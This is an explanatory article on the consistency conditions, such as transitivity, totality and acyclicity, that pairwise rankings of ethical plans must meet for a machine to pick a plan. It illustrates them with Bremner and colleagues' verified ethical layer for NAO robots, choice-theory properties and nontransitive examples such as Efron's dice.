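# Consistency conditions on the rankings machines use to choose ethical plans

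## Ethical layers, plans and comparison relations

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethical considerations into how machines choose what to do. In one common design, a robot or program generates several plans, predicts how each would turn out, and compares them two at a time on ethical criteria, such as how close each plan would leave a person to danger. The machine must then choose one plan from the whole set, which works only if the comparisons are consistent with one another. If it prefers plan x to plan y, y to z, and z to x, each preference may look reasonable on its own, but the three together don't determine a choice. Consistency conditions are requirements that rule out such patterns.

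Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield built the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning, which they describe in *On proactive, transparent and verifiable ethical reasoning for robots* (2019). Formal verification establishes by proof or exhaustive search, and not just by trials, that a program has a stated property. One property they wanted to verify was that the robot always settles on a plan. Their first attempt failed, and the second succeeded only after they assumed that the robot's comparisons were consistent.

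### The ethical layer

Bremner and colleagues describe most robot controllers as having three levels. The top level sets goals (retrieve the beer from the fridge), the middle level breaks a goal into tasks (move to the fridge, open the door), and the bottom level turns each task into movements. The ethical layer is a fourth part, between the tasks and the movements. It predicts the outcomes of candidate plans and picks or vetoes them on ethical criteria. A plan is one candidate course of action, which Bremner and colleagues mostly call a "task" or "behavioural alternative" and other papers call an "action".

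The controller first proposes some plans. In the demonstration, a plan is a place for the robot to walk to. A simulator then predicts what would happen under each plan. It assumes that the person walks in a straight line towards some object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops when they come within half a metre of the robot. The last assumption matters most because it lets the robot protect someone by standing in the way. For each plan, the simulator returns a few numbers, mostly distances, including how near the person would come to danger.

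A decision module checks these numbers. If every proposed plan would let the person come too close to danger, the module calls a planner, which adds three protective plans. In one, the robot meets the person at the earliest point on their predicted path that it can reach in time, and in the other two it meets them further along. The simulator runs these as well. The decision module then compares all the plans in pairs, looks for one that is preferred to every other, and passes it to the level that moves the robot. A recorder, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box, logs the numbers and the reasoning. The cycle repeats about once a second.

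They tested this with two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One NAO stood in for the human. Two objects, A and B, stood on the far side, and the experimenters designated A as dangerous. In one trial the "human" headed for A while the ethical robot's own goal was B. This gave the ethical robot five possible plans: walk to A, walk to B, or intercept the "human" at one of three points. Walking to A, walking to B and intercepting at the furthest point would all have let the "human" come too close to A. Of the two remaining plans, the decision module picked the one that kept the robot further from danger. The robot walked to the interception point, the "human" stopped, and the robot went on to B.

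The ethical layer needs a planner because a layer that can only veto cannot produce a plan the controller never proposes, such as walking into someone's path to rescue them. Keeping the layer separate from the rest of the controller also lets engineers verify it on its own.

Any such test needs a code of ethics to judge the robot by. Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics because they are familiar, simple and written for robots. The laws require a robot not to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; to obey humans; and to protect itself, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Bremner and colleagues did not give the laws any special status. They acknowledged failings, such as that the laws provide no way to choose when two people are in danger and only one can be saved, and noted that nobody agrees on what code a robot should follow. The same questions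 about ordering arise under any code that can be turned into measurable criteria and pairwise comparisons.

### Other systems that rank plans

The ethical layer had several predecessors, which differ in how much they compare plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor checked each proposed use of lethal force against prohibitions and obligations and vetoed it if it violated any. This kind of check evaluates plans one at a time, so it makes no comparisons that could be inconsistent with one another.

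The question of consistency arises once a machine has to choose the best of several plans. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) presented a robot that predicts the consequences of its own and others' actions, using a component that became known as a consequence engine. The robot, a small wheeled machine called an e-puck, had to reach a target while other e-pucks, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. With one "human" in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014) called the result a "minimally ethical robot" that seemed to follow Asimov's first and third laws, but said he was not claiming that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in a formal sense.

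The consequence engine scored each action by a weighted sum of factors such as closeness to the goal and danger to the "humans", and took the action with the highest score. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt it so that a verification program could examine it. Their version first keeps the actions with the least harmful outcomes for humans, then narrows those down to the least harmful for robots, without computing an overall score.

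Two more systems come from the same period. ETHAN, which Dennis, Fisher and others developed for exceptional situations involving unmanned aircraft, orders plans by the ethical principles they violate, under a policy that varies with the context. GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns its comparisons from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. To compare two actions, it scores both on each ethical feature, takes the differences between the scores, and looks up which action is preferable for differences of that size. The general approach is still in use. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) list GRACE among its recent successors. GRACE is an architecture that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of the system's goals.

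If every plan has a numerical score and the higher score wins, the comparisons are consistent: they cannot run in a circle, because numbers are ordered. Bremner and colleagues gave up the single score because a person reading the log has trouble seeing why a combined score came out as it did, and because arbitrary numerical values make the search required for verification very large or even infinite. They compared plans criterion by criterion instead. This made the decisions easier to follow, but consistency was no longer automatic and needed a separate argument.

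### Comparison relations and their properties

A *comparison relation* is a rule that determines, for any two plans, whether the first is preferred to the second. For example, suppose plans x, y and z would leave a person 2 metres, 1.5 metres and 1 metre from a hazard, respectively. Under the rule "prefer the plan that leaves the person further away", x is preferred to y, y to z, and x to z.

The relation is *transitive* if, whenever x is preferred to y and y to z, x is also preferred to z. The distance rule meets this condition, since 2 is more than 1.5, 1.5 is more than 1, and 2 is more than 1. A rule that ranked x over y and y over z but gave no preference between x and z would not be transitive. The relation is *antisymmetric* if no two different plans are each preferred to the other. A rule that ranked x over z and also z over x would not be antisymmetric, however it ranked y.

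Two different plans are *tied* on a criterion when neither is preferred to the other. If z also left the person at 1.5 metres, y and z would be tied, and x would still be preferred to both. A relation is *total* if no two different plans are tied, so the original distances give a total relation but the altered ones do not.

The altered distances do give a *strict weak order*, a relation that is strict (no plan is preferred to itself) and transitive, and in which ties are also transitive. The plans therefore fall into ranked groups, with x in the first and y and z together in the second. A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x.

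"Equally good" has two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logician Sören Halldén distinguished them in a 1957 book that scholars often treat as the start of the subject. In the negative sense, two things are equally good when neither is better. In the positive sense, they are equally good when anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Suppose the only preference among plans x, y and z is for x over z. Then x and y are tied in the negative sense but not in the positive one, since z is worse than x but not worse than y. "Tied" always has the negative sense here, as Bremner and colleagues define it. The two senses are equivalent in a strict weak order, because two plans with no preference between them stand in the same relation to every third plan.

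### Strict preference and "at least as good as"

"Preferred to" is a strict relation. Economists and philosophers often start from a weaker one, "at least as good as", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how to get from one to the other. Plan x is strictly preferred to y when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equal in value. Conversely, x is at least as good as y when x is better than y or equal to it in value.

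The term "antisymmetric" can stand for quite different conditions. Under the textbook definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for "at least as good as", the relation is antisymmetric if two plans can each be at least as good as the other only when they are the same plan. For this weak relation, antisymmetry therefore rules out two different plans having equal value.

Antisymmetry forbids much less when the relation is strict. If a strict, antisymmetric relation ranked x over y and y over x, then x and y would be the same plan, and that plan would be strictly preferred to itself, which is impossible. Conversely, a relation that never ranks two plans both ways satisfies the textbook condition automatically, because the condition applies only when that happens. For a strict relation, antisymmetry is therefore equivalent to the property logicians call asymmetry, which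 rules out ranking plans both ways but allows ties.

In their proofs for the robot, given in the supplement to their paper, Bremner and colleagues base antisymmetry on the assumption that no two plans share the same distance or time. A strict comparison is antisymmetric without that assumption. If two plans both leave the person 1.5 metres from danger, neither ranks above the other, so the condition still holds. The assumption rules out ties between plans with equal numbers, so it bears on totality rather than antisymmetry.

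Totality also has a weak counterpart, which economists call completeness. A ranking is complete if, for any two plans, at least one is at least as good as the other. Plans of equal value satisfy this condition, so a complete ranking can have many ties, while a total strict relation has none.

### When do pairwise comparisons settle what to do?

Three plans form three pairs. In each pair, either the first plan is preferred, the second is preferred, or the two are tied, so there are 27 possible patterns. All of them are antisymmetric, since no two plans are each preferred to the other. The patterns fall into seven kinds. A best plan is one that is preferred to every other available plan.

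| Kind of pattern | Example | Number | Transitive | Total | Strict weak order | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | x over y, y over z, x over z | 6 | yes | yes | yes | x |
| One plan ahead of two tied plans | x over y, x over z | 3 | yes | no | yes | x |
| Two tied plans ahead of one | x over z, y over z | 3 | yes | no | yes | none |
| Everything tied | no preferences | 1 | yes | no | yes | none |
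| A single preference | x over y, z tied with both | 6 | yes | no | no | none |
| Broken chain | x over y, y over z, x tied with z | 6 | no | no | no | none |
| Cycle | x over y, y over z, z over x | 2 | no | yes | no | none |

Only nine of the 27 patterns contain a best plan. Of the other 18, only two are cycles, and the remaining 16 involve ties. Cycles are the best-known failures, and the encyclopedia's entry on preferences uses one to argue that some preferences cannot guide a choice at all, because none of the three options has a better claim than the others.

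Bremner and colleagues name antisymmetry and transitivity as the conditions for picking a best plan. Nineteen patterns satisfy both, but ten of them have no best plan. Adding totality leaves only the six full rankings, each of which has a best plan. Totality is more than the choice requires, since a plan ranked ahead of two tied plans is also the best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who has to choose among five objects and prefers A to each of the others does not need to compare the other four.

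## How a best plan is picked from pairwise comparisons

Bremner and colleagues wrote BDIPython, a Python library, to program the robot's decision module. A program that uses it consists mainly of beliefs and rules. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the beliefs, and a body, which runs if the guard is true. The beliefs include the available plans, and one type of guard searches these plans for a best one, using a comparison relation that the programmer supplies. If the search succeeds, the body adds the belief that the chosen plan is the current plan, and the level that moves the robot acts on that belief.

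If there is no best plan, the guard is false, the rule counts as inapplicable, and the robot selects nothing. The module has two such rules, one for when the robot believes the person is close to danger and one for when it does not, so if one rule yields no best plan, the robot cannot use the other instead.

Suppose the robot has three plans, x, y and z. The program checks each plan against each of the others, which makes six checks. If x is preferred to y, y to z, and x to z, then x passes both of its checks and becomes the current plan.

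If one preference changes so that z is preferred to x, the three plans form a cycle in which x loses to z, y loses to x, and z loses to y. Every pair still has a clear winner, but each plan loses to another, so the robot can't pick a best one.

In a third case, x and y are tied and both are preferred to z. Each passes against z but fails against the other, so the robot again selects nothing, although either x or y would have been fine. Oddly, the robot would do better with fewer options. If x became unavailable, y would be preferred to z, the only other plan, and the robot would select y.

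### The third condition

As the patterns for three plans show, antisymmetry and transitivity do not guarantee a best plan. The simplest counterexample is a relation that never prefers any plan to any other. It has both properties, because a violation of either would need at least one preference. Yet no menu of two or more plans has a best plan under this relation. (A menu is the set of plans available for one choice.)

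The missing condition is totality. Bremner and colleagues do not list it, but it follows from an assumption they made for the verification. Their relation compares plans on several criteria in turn, ending with walking distance or waiting time. On the earlier criteria, two plans can tie. On the last, one plan is always preferred, because they assumed that no two plans share a distance or time. The last criterion therefore separates any two plans that tie on everything else, which makes the whole relation total. Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to further work.

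For a total and antisymmetric relation, every finite menu has a best plan if and only if the relation is transitive.

To prove this, suppose the relation is transitive. If a menu has only one plan, that plan is trivially the best. Now suppose that b is the best plan on some menu, and add a new plan, c. By totality, either b is preferred to c or c is preferred to b. In the first case, b is still the best plan. In the second, take any other plan y on the old menu. Since c is preferred to b and b is preferred to y, c is preferred to y by transitivity. So c is the best plan on the larger menu. We can build any finite menu by adding plans one at a time, so every finite menu has a best plan.

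For the other direction, suppose the relation is not transitive. Then for some plans x, y and z, x is preferred to y and y to z, but x is not preferred to z. No plan is preferred to itself, so x differs from y and y from z. x and z also differ, because otherwise x and y would each be preferred to the other, which antisymmetry rules out. By totality, then, z is preferred to x. The three plans form a cycle, so a menu of just these three has no best plan.

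This second half of the proof needs only a menu of three. So if a total, antisymmetric relation has a best plan on every menu of three, it has one on every finite menu, and a designer does not need to check for longer cycles. Totality is also necessary for every menu to have a best plan, because a menu of two tied plans has none. Antisymmetry ensures there is never more than one best plan, since two best plans would each have to be preferred to the other.

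The menu has to be finite. *Reasoning about general preference relations* (Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer, 2022) gives the example of an endless chain of options in which each is preferred to the one before, so none is best. A robot that compares five places to walk to does not have this problem.

### Cycles below the top

The theorem concerns all menus at once, but choosing from a single menu requires much less. For example, if b is preferred to x, y and z, it passes all its checks and the robot selects it, even if the preferences among x, y and z form a cycle.

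This situation is common among the possible patterns. With four plans and no ties, there are 64 patterns of preference, and 32 of them have a best plan. Of those 32, 24 are full rankings and the other eight have a cycle among the three lower plans. With five plans, the number the robot had in the rescue trial, there are 1,024 patterns, and 320 have a best plan. Of those 320, 120 are full rankings and the other 200 have a cycle somewhere below the best plan. These counts don't show how often each pattern would come up in practice.

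Such a cycle is harmless only while the best plan is available. If something blocks b, the robot is left with x, y and z and cannot choose.

The reverse can happen when the cycle is at the top. Grossi and colleagues imagine a group of friends in which a majority prefers pizza to curry, curry to fries, and fries to pizza. A majority also prefers each of these to burgers. Bob has to order for everyone. There is no best option, so a rule that requires Bob to order the best option gives no guidance and does not even rule out burgers, which everybody ranks last. If the pizza place is closed, however, Bob should order curry, because the majority prefers it to both fries and burgers.

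### The same cycle under other procedures

The robot's rule considers every ordered pair of plans, which means 20 pairs for five plans. A programmer could instead go through the list once, keeping the leading plan so far and replacing it whenever the next plan is preferred to it. This takes only four comparisons for five plans. If there is a best plan, the single pass always finds it, because that plan takes the lead when its turn comes and no later plan replaces it.

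With a cycle, the single pass still returns a plan, but the order of the list determines which one, and the ethical criteria have no influence. Suppose again that x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. If the list reads x, y, z, then x stays ahead of y, z replaces x, and the result is z. If it reads y, z, x, the result is x, and if it reads z, x, y, the result is y. The last plan in the list is always chosen, because whichever of the first two plans is preferred to the other, the third is preferred to that one.

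This failure is also hard to detect. With the list x, y, z, the program compares x with y and then z with x, but never y with z. A log of the decision would show two correct comparisons but not the preference for y over z that completes the cycle. The robot's rule uses every pair, so a cycle at the top can be detected because the rule fails to choose a plan.

Sorting the plans and taking the first has similar problems. One simple method, insertion sort, takes the plans one at a time and moves each up the list until it reaches a plan that it is not preferred to. Given x, y, z in that order, it leaves y below x and z below y, without comparing z with x. It therefore puts x first, although the single pass chose z from the same list.

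Programming languages therefore place conditions on the comparisons a programmer supplies for sorting. The documentation for Java's Comparator interface requires that swapping two items reverses the result, that the comparison is transitive, and that two items that compare as equal give the same result against any third item. The C++ standard requires a strict weak order, which imposes the same conditions. Both allow ties, so they require less than totality. If the comparison breaks these conditions, Java's sorting method may stop with an error. In C++ the behaviour is undefined, meaning the standard sets no limits on what the program may do.

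Numerical scores cannot form a cycle, so any scores a designer gives the three plans will contradict at least one of the three preferences in the cycle. Scoring plans, as in Winfield's earlier robot, therefore avoids cycles by overriding some pairwise comparisons that a person might have made.

| Procedure | x over y, y over z, x over z | x over y, y over z, z over x | x and y tied, both over z |
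|---|---|---|---|
| Best-plan rule | x | no plan | no plan |
| Single pass | x | the last plan in the list | x or y, whichever is listed first |
| Insertion sort, then take the first | x | depends on the list | x or y, whichever is listed first |
| Highest score | x | cannot arise | x and y share the top score |

### Undominated plans

Choice theory, which studies how choices from different menus relate, usually uses a weaker standard than the best plan. A plan is undominated if no other available plan is preferred to it. When x and y are tied and both are preferred to z, there is no best plan, but x and y are both undominated. Grossi and colleagues call undominated options "maximal" and best ones "optimal". They prove that the two notions coincide when the relation is total, so they can differ only when there are ties.

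The condition for having an undominated plan is weaker too. Brandt and Dong (2022) note in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* that every finite menu has an undominated option if and only if the relation is acyclic, meaning that it contains no cycles of any length. If every plan in a finite menu is dominated, we can move from any plan to one that is preferred to it, then to one preferred to that, and so on. Because the menu is finite, this path must eventually return to a plan it has already visited, which completes a cycle. Conversely, if a relation contains a cycle, the plans in the cycle make up a menu in which every plan is dominated.

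Quasi-transitivity, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1969, is stronger than acyclicity and weaker than full transitivity. A weak relation ("at least as good as") is quasi-transitive if the strict preferences within it are transitive, whether or not the ties are. Choice theorists usually apply "transitive" to the weak relation, while here it describes strict preference. What they call quasi-transitive is therefore called transitive here, and what they call transitive corresponds to a strict weak order if the weak relation is complete.

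Of the 27 patterns for three plans, 25 are acyclic. These are the 19 transitive patterns and the six broken chains, such as the one where x is preferred to y and y to z, but x and z are tied.

Broken chains can make the single pass return a dominated plan. In this example, x is the only undominated plan. But if the list reads z, x, y, then z stays in the lead when x comes up because the two are tied, and y then replaces z. The program returns y even though x is preferred to it. So an acyclic relation guarantees that an undominated plan exists, but not that a single pass will find it.

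Transitivity guarantees that no plan is preferred to the final leader. Each new leader is preferred to the one it replaced, and so, by transitivity, to all earlier leaders. Suppose some plan p were preferred to the final leader. Then p would also have been preferred to whichever plan was leading when p came up, and would have taken the lead. The final leader would later have replaced p, directly or through a chain of replacements, and so would be preferred to p. Antisymmetry rules this out, because the two plans would each be preferred to the other.

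### Choices from larger and smaller menus

The conditions so far apply to the comparison relation. Choice theorists also place conditions on the choices themselves, which are useful when a system's internal comparisons are hidden. These conditions apply to a choice function, which takes any menu of plans and returns one or more of them as chosen.

The most basic condition is Sen's property *alpha*, which requires that a plan chosen from a menu still be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The single pass violates alpha when the relation has a cycle. The program chooses z from the list x, y, z. Removing x, which was not chosen, changes the choice to y, because y is preferred to z.

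Choosing the undominated plans always satisfies alpha, and so does choosing the best plan when there is one. Grossi and colleagues prove this for any relation. If no plan on the larger menu is preferred to z, then no plan on a smaller menu drawn from it is either.

Sen's property *beta* requires that if two plans are both chosen from a menu, then when more plans are added, either both are still chosen or neither is. The broken chain violates this condition. On a menu of x and z, which are tied, both plans are undominated. Adding y rules out z, because y is preferred to z, and leaves only x undominated. Whether z is chosen therefore depends on the presence of y, even though y is not chosen from the full menu.

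Brandt and Dong set out several theorems that link such properties to the relation behind the choices. One by Georges Bordes implies that a choice function satisfies alpha and beta if and only if it always returns the undominated plans of some strict weak order. For an acyclic relation, the corresponding conditions are alpha and *gamma*, which requires that a plan chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined. For a transitive strict relation, the choice function must also satisfy a condition often named after Mark Aizerman, which requires that discarding only unchosen plans never adds new plans to the choice. The broken chain fails both Aizerman's condition and beta.

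Not everyone insists on alpha. In social choice theory, which aims to combine the preferences of many people, Brandt and Dong describe alpha as mainly responsible for the impossibility results, while gamma seems much less harmful. In their example, the function chooses x and y from a menu of x, y and z, but only x when the unchosen z is removed. This violates alpha but not gamma. No single relation can explain these choices, but a relation that varies with the menu can, provided that a preference never disappears when options are removed. In the example, x is preferred to y when only those two are available, and that preference disappears when z is added.

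Another condition, *path independence*, comes from the economist Charles Plott. It says that one can divide a menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners, with the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. If C(A) stands for the plans chosen from menu A, the condition is

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

In the rescue trial, the robot could choose from two destinations supplied by the controller and three interception points supplied by the planner. With a path-independent choice function, the module could pick the best plan from each group and then compare those two, without comparing every plan with every other.

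Path independence follows from alpha and Aizerman's condition. Alpha implies that any plan chosen from the whole menu is also chosen from whichever part contains it, so it reaches the final round and, by alpha again, is chosen there. The final round therefore leaves out only plans that the function would not have chosen from the whole menu. Aizerman's condition implies that removing these plans cannot cause any new plan to be chosen, so choosing in rounds gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once.

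For undominated plans, then, a transitive relation is enough for path independence, but an acyclic one is not. If the broken chain is split with x and y in one part and z in the other, the first round eliminates y, and x and z go through. They are tied, so the final round chooses both, although z would have been eliminated if y had still been there.

### Testing ethical principles against these conditions

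Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, apply conditions of this kind to machine ethics. They treat an ethical principle as a function that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones, if any. In their example, a robot in a burning office building can put out the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them first, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out.

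They tested five principles. Utilitarianism, which permits the plans with the most overall good, satisfied all seven conditions they took from choice theory, including alpha and a version of beta. This is to be expected of a rule that picks the highest score. What they call hedonism permits any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start. It satisfied every condition except the one requiring that at least one plan always be permissible, because sometimes every available plan makes things worse.

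The other three principles concern harm. The strictest, harm avoidance, rejects any plan that leads to a harm, unless every available plan leads to that same harm. All three satisfy alpha but fail Aizerman's condition, and they too can leave no plan permissible.

In the fire example, if injury and damage both count as harms, harm avoidance permits no plan. Evacuating first lets the building burn, which another plan would have avoided, and putting out the fire first leaves people injured, which evacuation would have avoided. But if the only available plans start by putting out the fire, injury is unavoidable, so the principle permits them all. Removing impermissible plans has made other plans permissible. The best-plan rule behaved similarly when the pizza place closed.

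Limarga and colleagues argue that an empty result is not necessarily a defect, because in an ethical dilemma every plan may violate the principle, and then none is appropriate. This is reasonable if the purpose is to judge plans, but less satisfactory for a robot that has to act. Doing nothing also has consequences, and under Asimov's first law a robot can be at fault for harm it allows through inaction.

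A more general doubt is whether choices can be inconsistent with one another at all. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, a dinner guest might take an apple from a basket of two but, out of politeness, take nothing when only one is left. The guest isn't confused, but the choices violate alpha because the guest takes an apple from the larger menu and declines the same apple when the other one is gone.

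Critics have replied that such examples leave something out of the description. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, and the violation disappears once the description includes that difference. Similarly, if a robot walks to B while a person heads for danger, a designer who wants alpha to hold has to decide whether this counts as the same plan when the robot could have stopped the person as when it could not.

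## Scoring plans by distance and travel time

A robot has to compare plans using quantities it can measure. In the controller that Bremner and colleagues designed, a simulator first predicts each plan's outcome and turns it into five numbers. These numbers are the only information the decision module receives about how a plan would turn out.

### The five measures and the simulation behind them

| Measure | Better when | What it stands for |
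|---|---|---|
| Person's distance to danger | longer | the person's safety |
| Robot's distance to danger | longer | the robot's own safety |
| Robot's distance to its objective | shorter | obedience, if a person set the objective |
| Waiting time at the intercept point | longer | a margin for errors in the prediction |
| Walking distance | shorter | a lower risk of falling over |

The first three correspond to Asimov's laws, with distance as a substitute for harm. Bremner and colleagues assume that danger grows as the person or the robot gets closer to a dangerous object. In their trials, the robot considered its distance to the objective only when the "human" had ordered it to go there.

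They added the other two measures to make interceptions more likely to succeed. Waiting time is how long before the person the robot would reach the intercept point. If the robot arrives well ahead, it can still succeed when the simulator has misjudged a speed or a path. Waiting time counts when the person is far from danger, and walking distance when the person is close. (The verbal gloss on one of the formal definitions gives the shorter wait as the better one, but the formula and the explanation elsewhere in the paper both favour the longer wait.)

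Designers can add other measures, provided that each produces a number. This requirement makes some ethical concerns hard to include. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict threats to safety but does little to show whether a plan puts someone's free will or autonomy at risk.

To produce the numbers, the simulator works out where the person and the robot would end up. It projects a line in the direction the person is walking and takes the object closest to that line as the person's goal. Then it moves the person to that object and the robot along the shortest path to the plan's target, stopping both if they come within 0.5 m of each other. The robot also stops 0.5 m from a dangerous object. If the person is standing still, the simulator cannot infer a goal, and the robot treats the person as safe.

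The model is crude, but Bremner and colleagues considered it adequate for an arena with only a few objects. In the rescue trial, the simulated travel times were inaccurate, so the robot met the "human" from the side instead of on its path. The rescue still worked because the robot kept revising its target as new positions came in.

### Two intercept points

In the trials, the "human" walked at about 0.02 m/s and the ethical robot at about 0.04 m/s. Suppose they move at these speeds and the robot is considering two points, P and Q, where it could intercept the "human" on its path.

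| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead of the person | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
| Person's travel time | 40 s | 50 s |
| Robot's walking distance | 1.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Robot's travel time | 30 s | 35 s |
| Robot's waiting time | 10 s | 15 s |

Waiting time favours Q and walking distance favours P, so the choice depends on which of them the robot uses.

With these speeds, scoring by waiting time always ranks the later point higher. Q is 0.2 m further along the path than P, so the person takes another 10 seconds to reach it. The robot has to walk at most 0.2 m further, because it could go to P and follow the path from there, and that takes it only 5 seconds. The example uses this worst case, and the wait at Q is still 5 seconds longer. The same reasoning applies to any two points on the path as long as the robot is faster than the person.

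Bremner and colleagues saw this effect when they switched on the waiting-time rule. Of the three intercept points, the furthest would have let the "human" get too close to danger. The robot chose the middle point over the earliest because it allowed a longer wait, and this time the robot met the "human" on its path.

The 10-second waiting time is better understood as a safety margin than as a prediction, because the robot would not stand at P for that long. When the robot was due to arrive, after 30 seconds, the person would be only 0.2 m from P, so the half-metre rule would already have stopped them both. The robot would have to reach P 25 seconds before the person to get there before the rule applied.

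### Why one number per plan guarantees transitivity

Let v(x) be the number that a measure gives to plan x, and suppose that higher is better. The comparison rule is then

x is preferred to y if and only if v(x) > v(y).

If x is preferred to y and y to z, then v(x) > v(y) and v(y) > v(z), so v(x) > v(z) and x is preferred to z. Two plans can't each be preferred to the other, because v(x) and v(y) can't each be greater than the other. Plans with equal numbers are tied, and equality is transitive, so the relation is a strict weak order. For a measure where lower is better, such as walking distance, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.

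Conversely, we can turn any strict weak order on a finite menu into scores by counting how many plans each plan is preferred to. If x is preferred to y, then x is also preferred to every plan that y is preferred to. The count for x includes all of those plans plus y itself, so x gets the higher score. Tied plans get the same score. A designer who insists on a strict weak order is therefore asking for comparisons that some score could reproduce.

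In one line of their supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that their comparisons are transitive because relations between distances and times are transitive. This argument works only if each plan keeps the same number throughout a round of comparisons and the numbers for all plans measure the same thing. Their controller meets both conditions on each measure, but the robot also applies cutoffs, which need separate treatment.

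The robot's ranking is transitive even if the numbers are inaccurate. But inaccurate numbers may still lead it to pick the wrong plan, for example if the simulator overestimates the person's speed.

### Simulating a plan again for each comparison

The controller simulates each plan before the decision module compares any of them. BDIPython lets the programmer either store a quantity as a belief or calculate it when it is needed, so a comparison rule could instead run the simulator each time it needs a number. With a noisy simulator, rerunning it could give the same plan different numbers in different comparisons.

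Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculated how often this kind of procedure produces a cycle. They considered a decision maker who compares uncertain options in pairs, and who draws a new sample from both options for every comparison. If Pr(x > y) is the probability that the sample from x is higher than the sample from y, and exact ties never occur, the probability of a cycle among three options is

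Pr(x > y) Pr(y > z) Pr(z > x) + Pr(x > z) Pr(z > y) Pr(y > x).

For three plans that are equally good and equally noisy, every probability in the formula is 1/2, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Rubinstein and Segal proved that the probability of a cycle can never exceed 8/27, about 30%. It reaches this limit if, for example, x always yields 2, y yields 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise, and z yields 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.

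They regarded this limit as low because they were asking whether people who compare options this way would get stuck often enough to abandon the method. But a 30% failure rate would be terrible for a robot that is trying to stop someone from walking into danger, and the rate rises with more plans. If five plans are equally good and equally noisy, and each pair of plans is compared using a new pair of samples, then every pattern of preference without ties is equally likely. Only 31% of those patterns have a best plan.

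The robot's best-plan rule would do slightly worse than this because it checks each pair in both directions. If every check used new samples, x could rank above y in one check and below it in the other, so the comparisons would not even be antisymmetric. The chance that at least one of the five plans passes all its checks would fall to about 28%.

If the decision maker reuses the value from the previous comparison but forgets older ones, Rubinstein and Segal's limit for three options falls only from 8/27 to 1/4. A robot has no reason to discard any values. If it samples each plan once and uses that number in every comparison, cycles are impossible, although the plan it picks still depends partly on chance.

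### Judging each pair by a different hazard

Bremner and colleagues had only one dangerous object in the arena, so "distance to danger" had a single meaning. With several hazards, a designer has to decide which distance to use. It might seem reasonable to judge each pair of plans by the hazard on which they differ most, since that is where the choice makes the biggest difference. Suppose that three plans would leave the person at these distances from three hazards, in metres:

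| Plan | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Plans x and y differ most on hazard 1, which favours x. Plans y and z differ most on hazard 2, which favours y, and z and x differ most on hazard 3, which favours z. This produces a cycle even though every distance is fixed and exact. The distances are also geometrically possible, with the hazards at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of about 2.65 m.

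Comparing each pair of plans by a majority of hazards also produces a cycle, but in the opposite direction. Two of the three hazards favour y over x, two favour z over y, and two favour x over z. Scoring each plan by its distance to the *nearest* hazard avoids a cycle because each plan gets a single number. Here that distance is 1 m for all three plans, so they are tied.

### Routes with uncertain travel times

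So far each plan has had a single definite outcome, or at least a single sampled one. A more detailed simulator might return several possible travel times for each route, with their probabilities, and the robot would then need a way to compare the routes. An obvious choice is to prefer the route that is more likely to be faster.

For example, three routes could have independent travel times. The first takes 2, 4 or 9 minutes, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7, with each time equally likely. We can call them 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7.

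Any two routes have nine equally likely combinations of times. When 1-6-8 is compared with 2-4-9, the 1 beats all three times, while the 6 and the 8 each beat only the 9, so 1-6-8 arrives first in five of the nine cases. Likewise, 2-4-9 arrives before 3-5-7, and 3-5-7 before 1-6-8, in five of nine cases each. The preferences form a cycle, although every route takes 5 minutes on average.

Each probability of 5/9 is exact, so the problem does not come from faulty simulation. The rule fails the requirement of one number per plan, though less obviously, because 5/9 describes a pair of routes and neither route has its own score that stays the same from one comparison to the next.

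Komisarski's Polish lecture slides, *Nieprzechodniość w porządkach zmiennych losowych*, trace what is probably the oldest example of such a cycle to the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła in 1959. The question came from the study of the strength of materials. Lebedev explains in *Nontransitive triplets of continuous random variables and their applications* (2019) that it concerned iron bars from three factories, whose strengths can form the same kind of cycle when someone compares the bars in pairs. Trybuła returned to the subject in *On the paradox of three random variables* (1961).

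Many people know the effect from nontransitive dice, which Martin Gardner described in *Scientific American* in 1970 and credited to the statistician Bradley Efron. Writing each of a route's times on two faces of a six-sided die turns the three routes into such dice. Whichever die one player picks, the other can pick one that is more likely to win.

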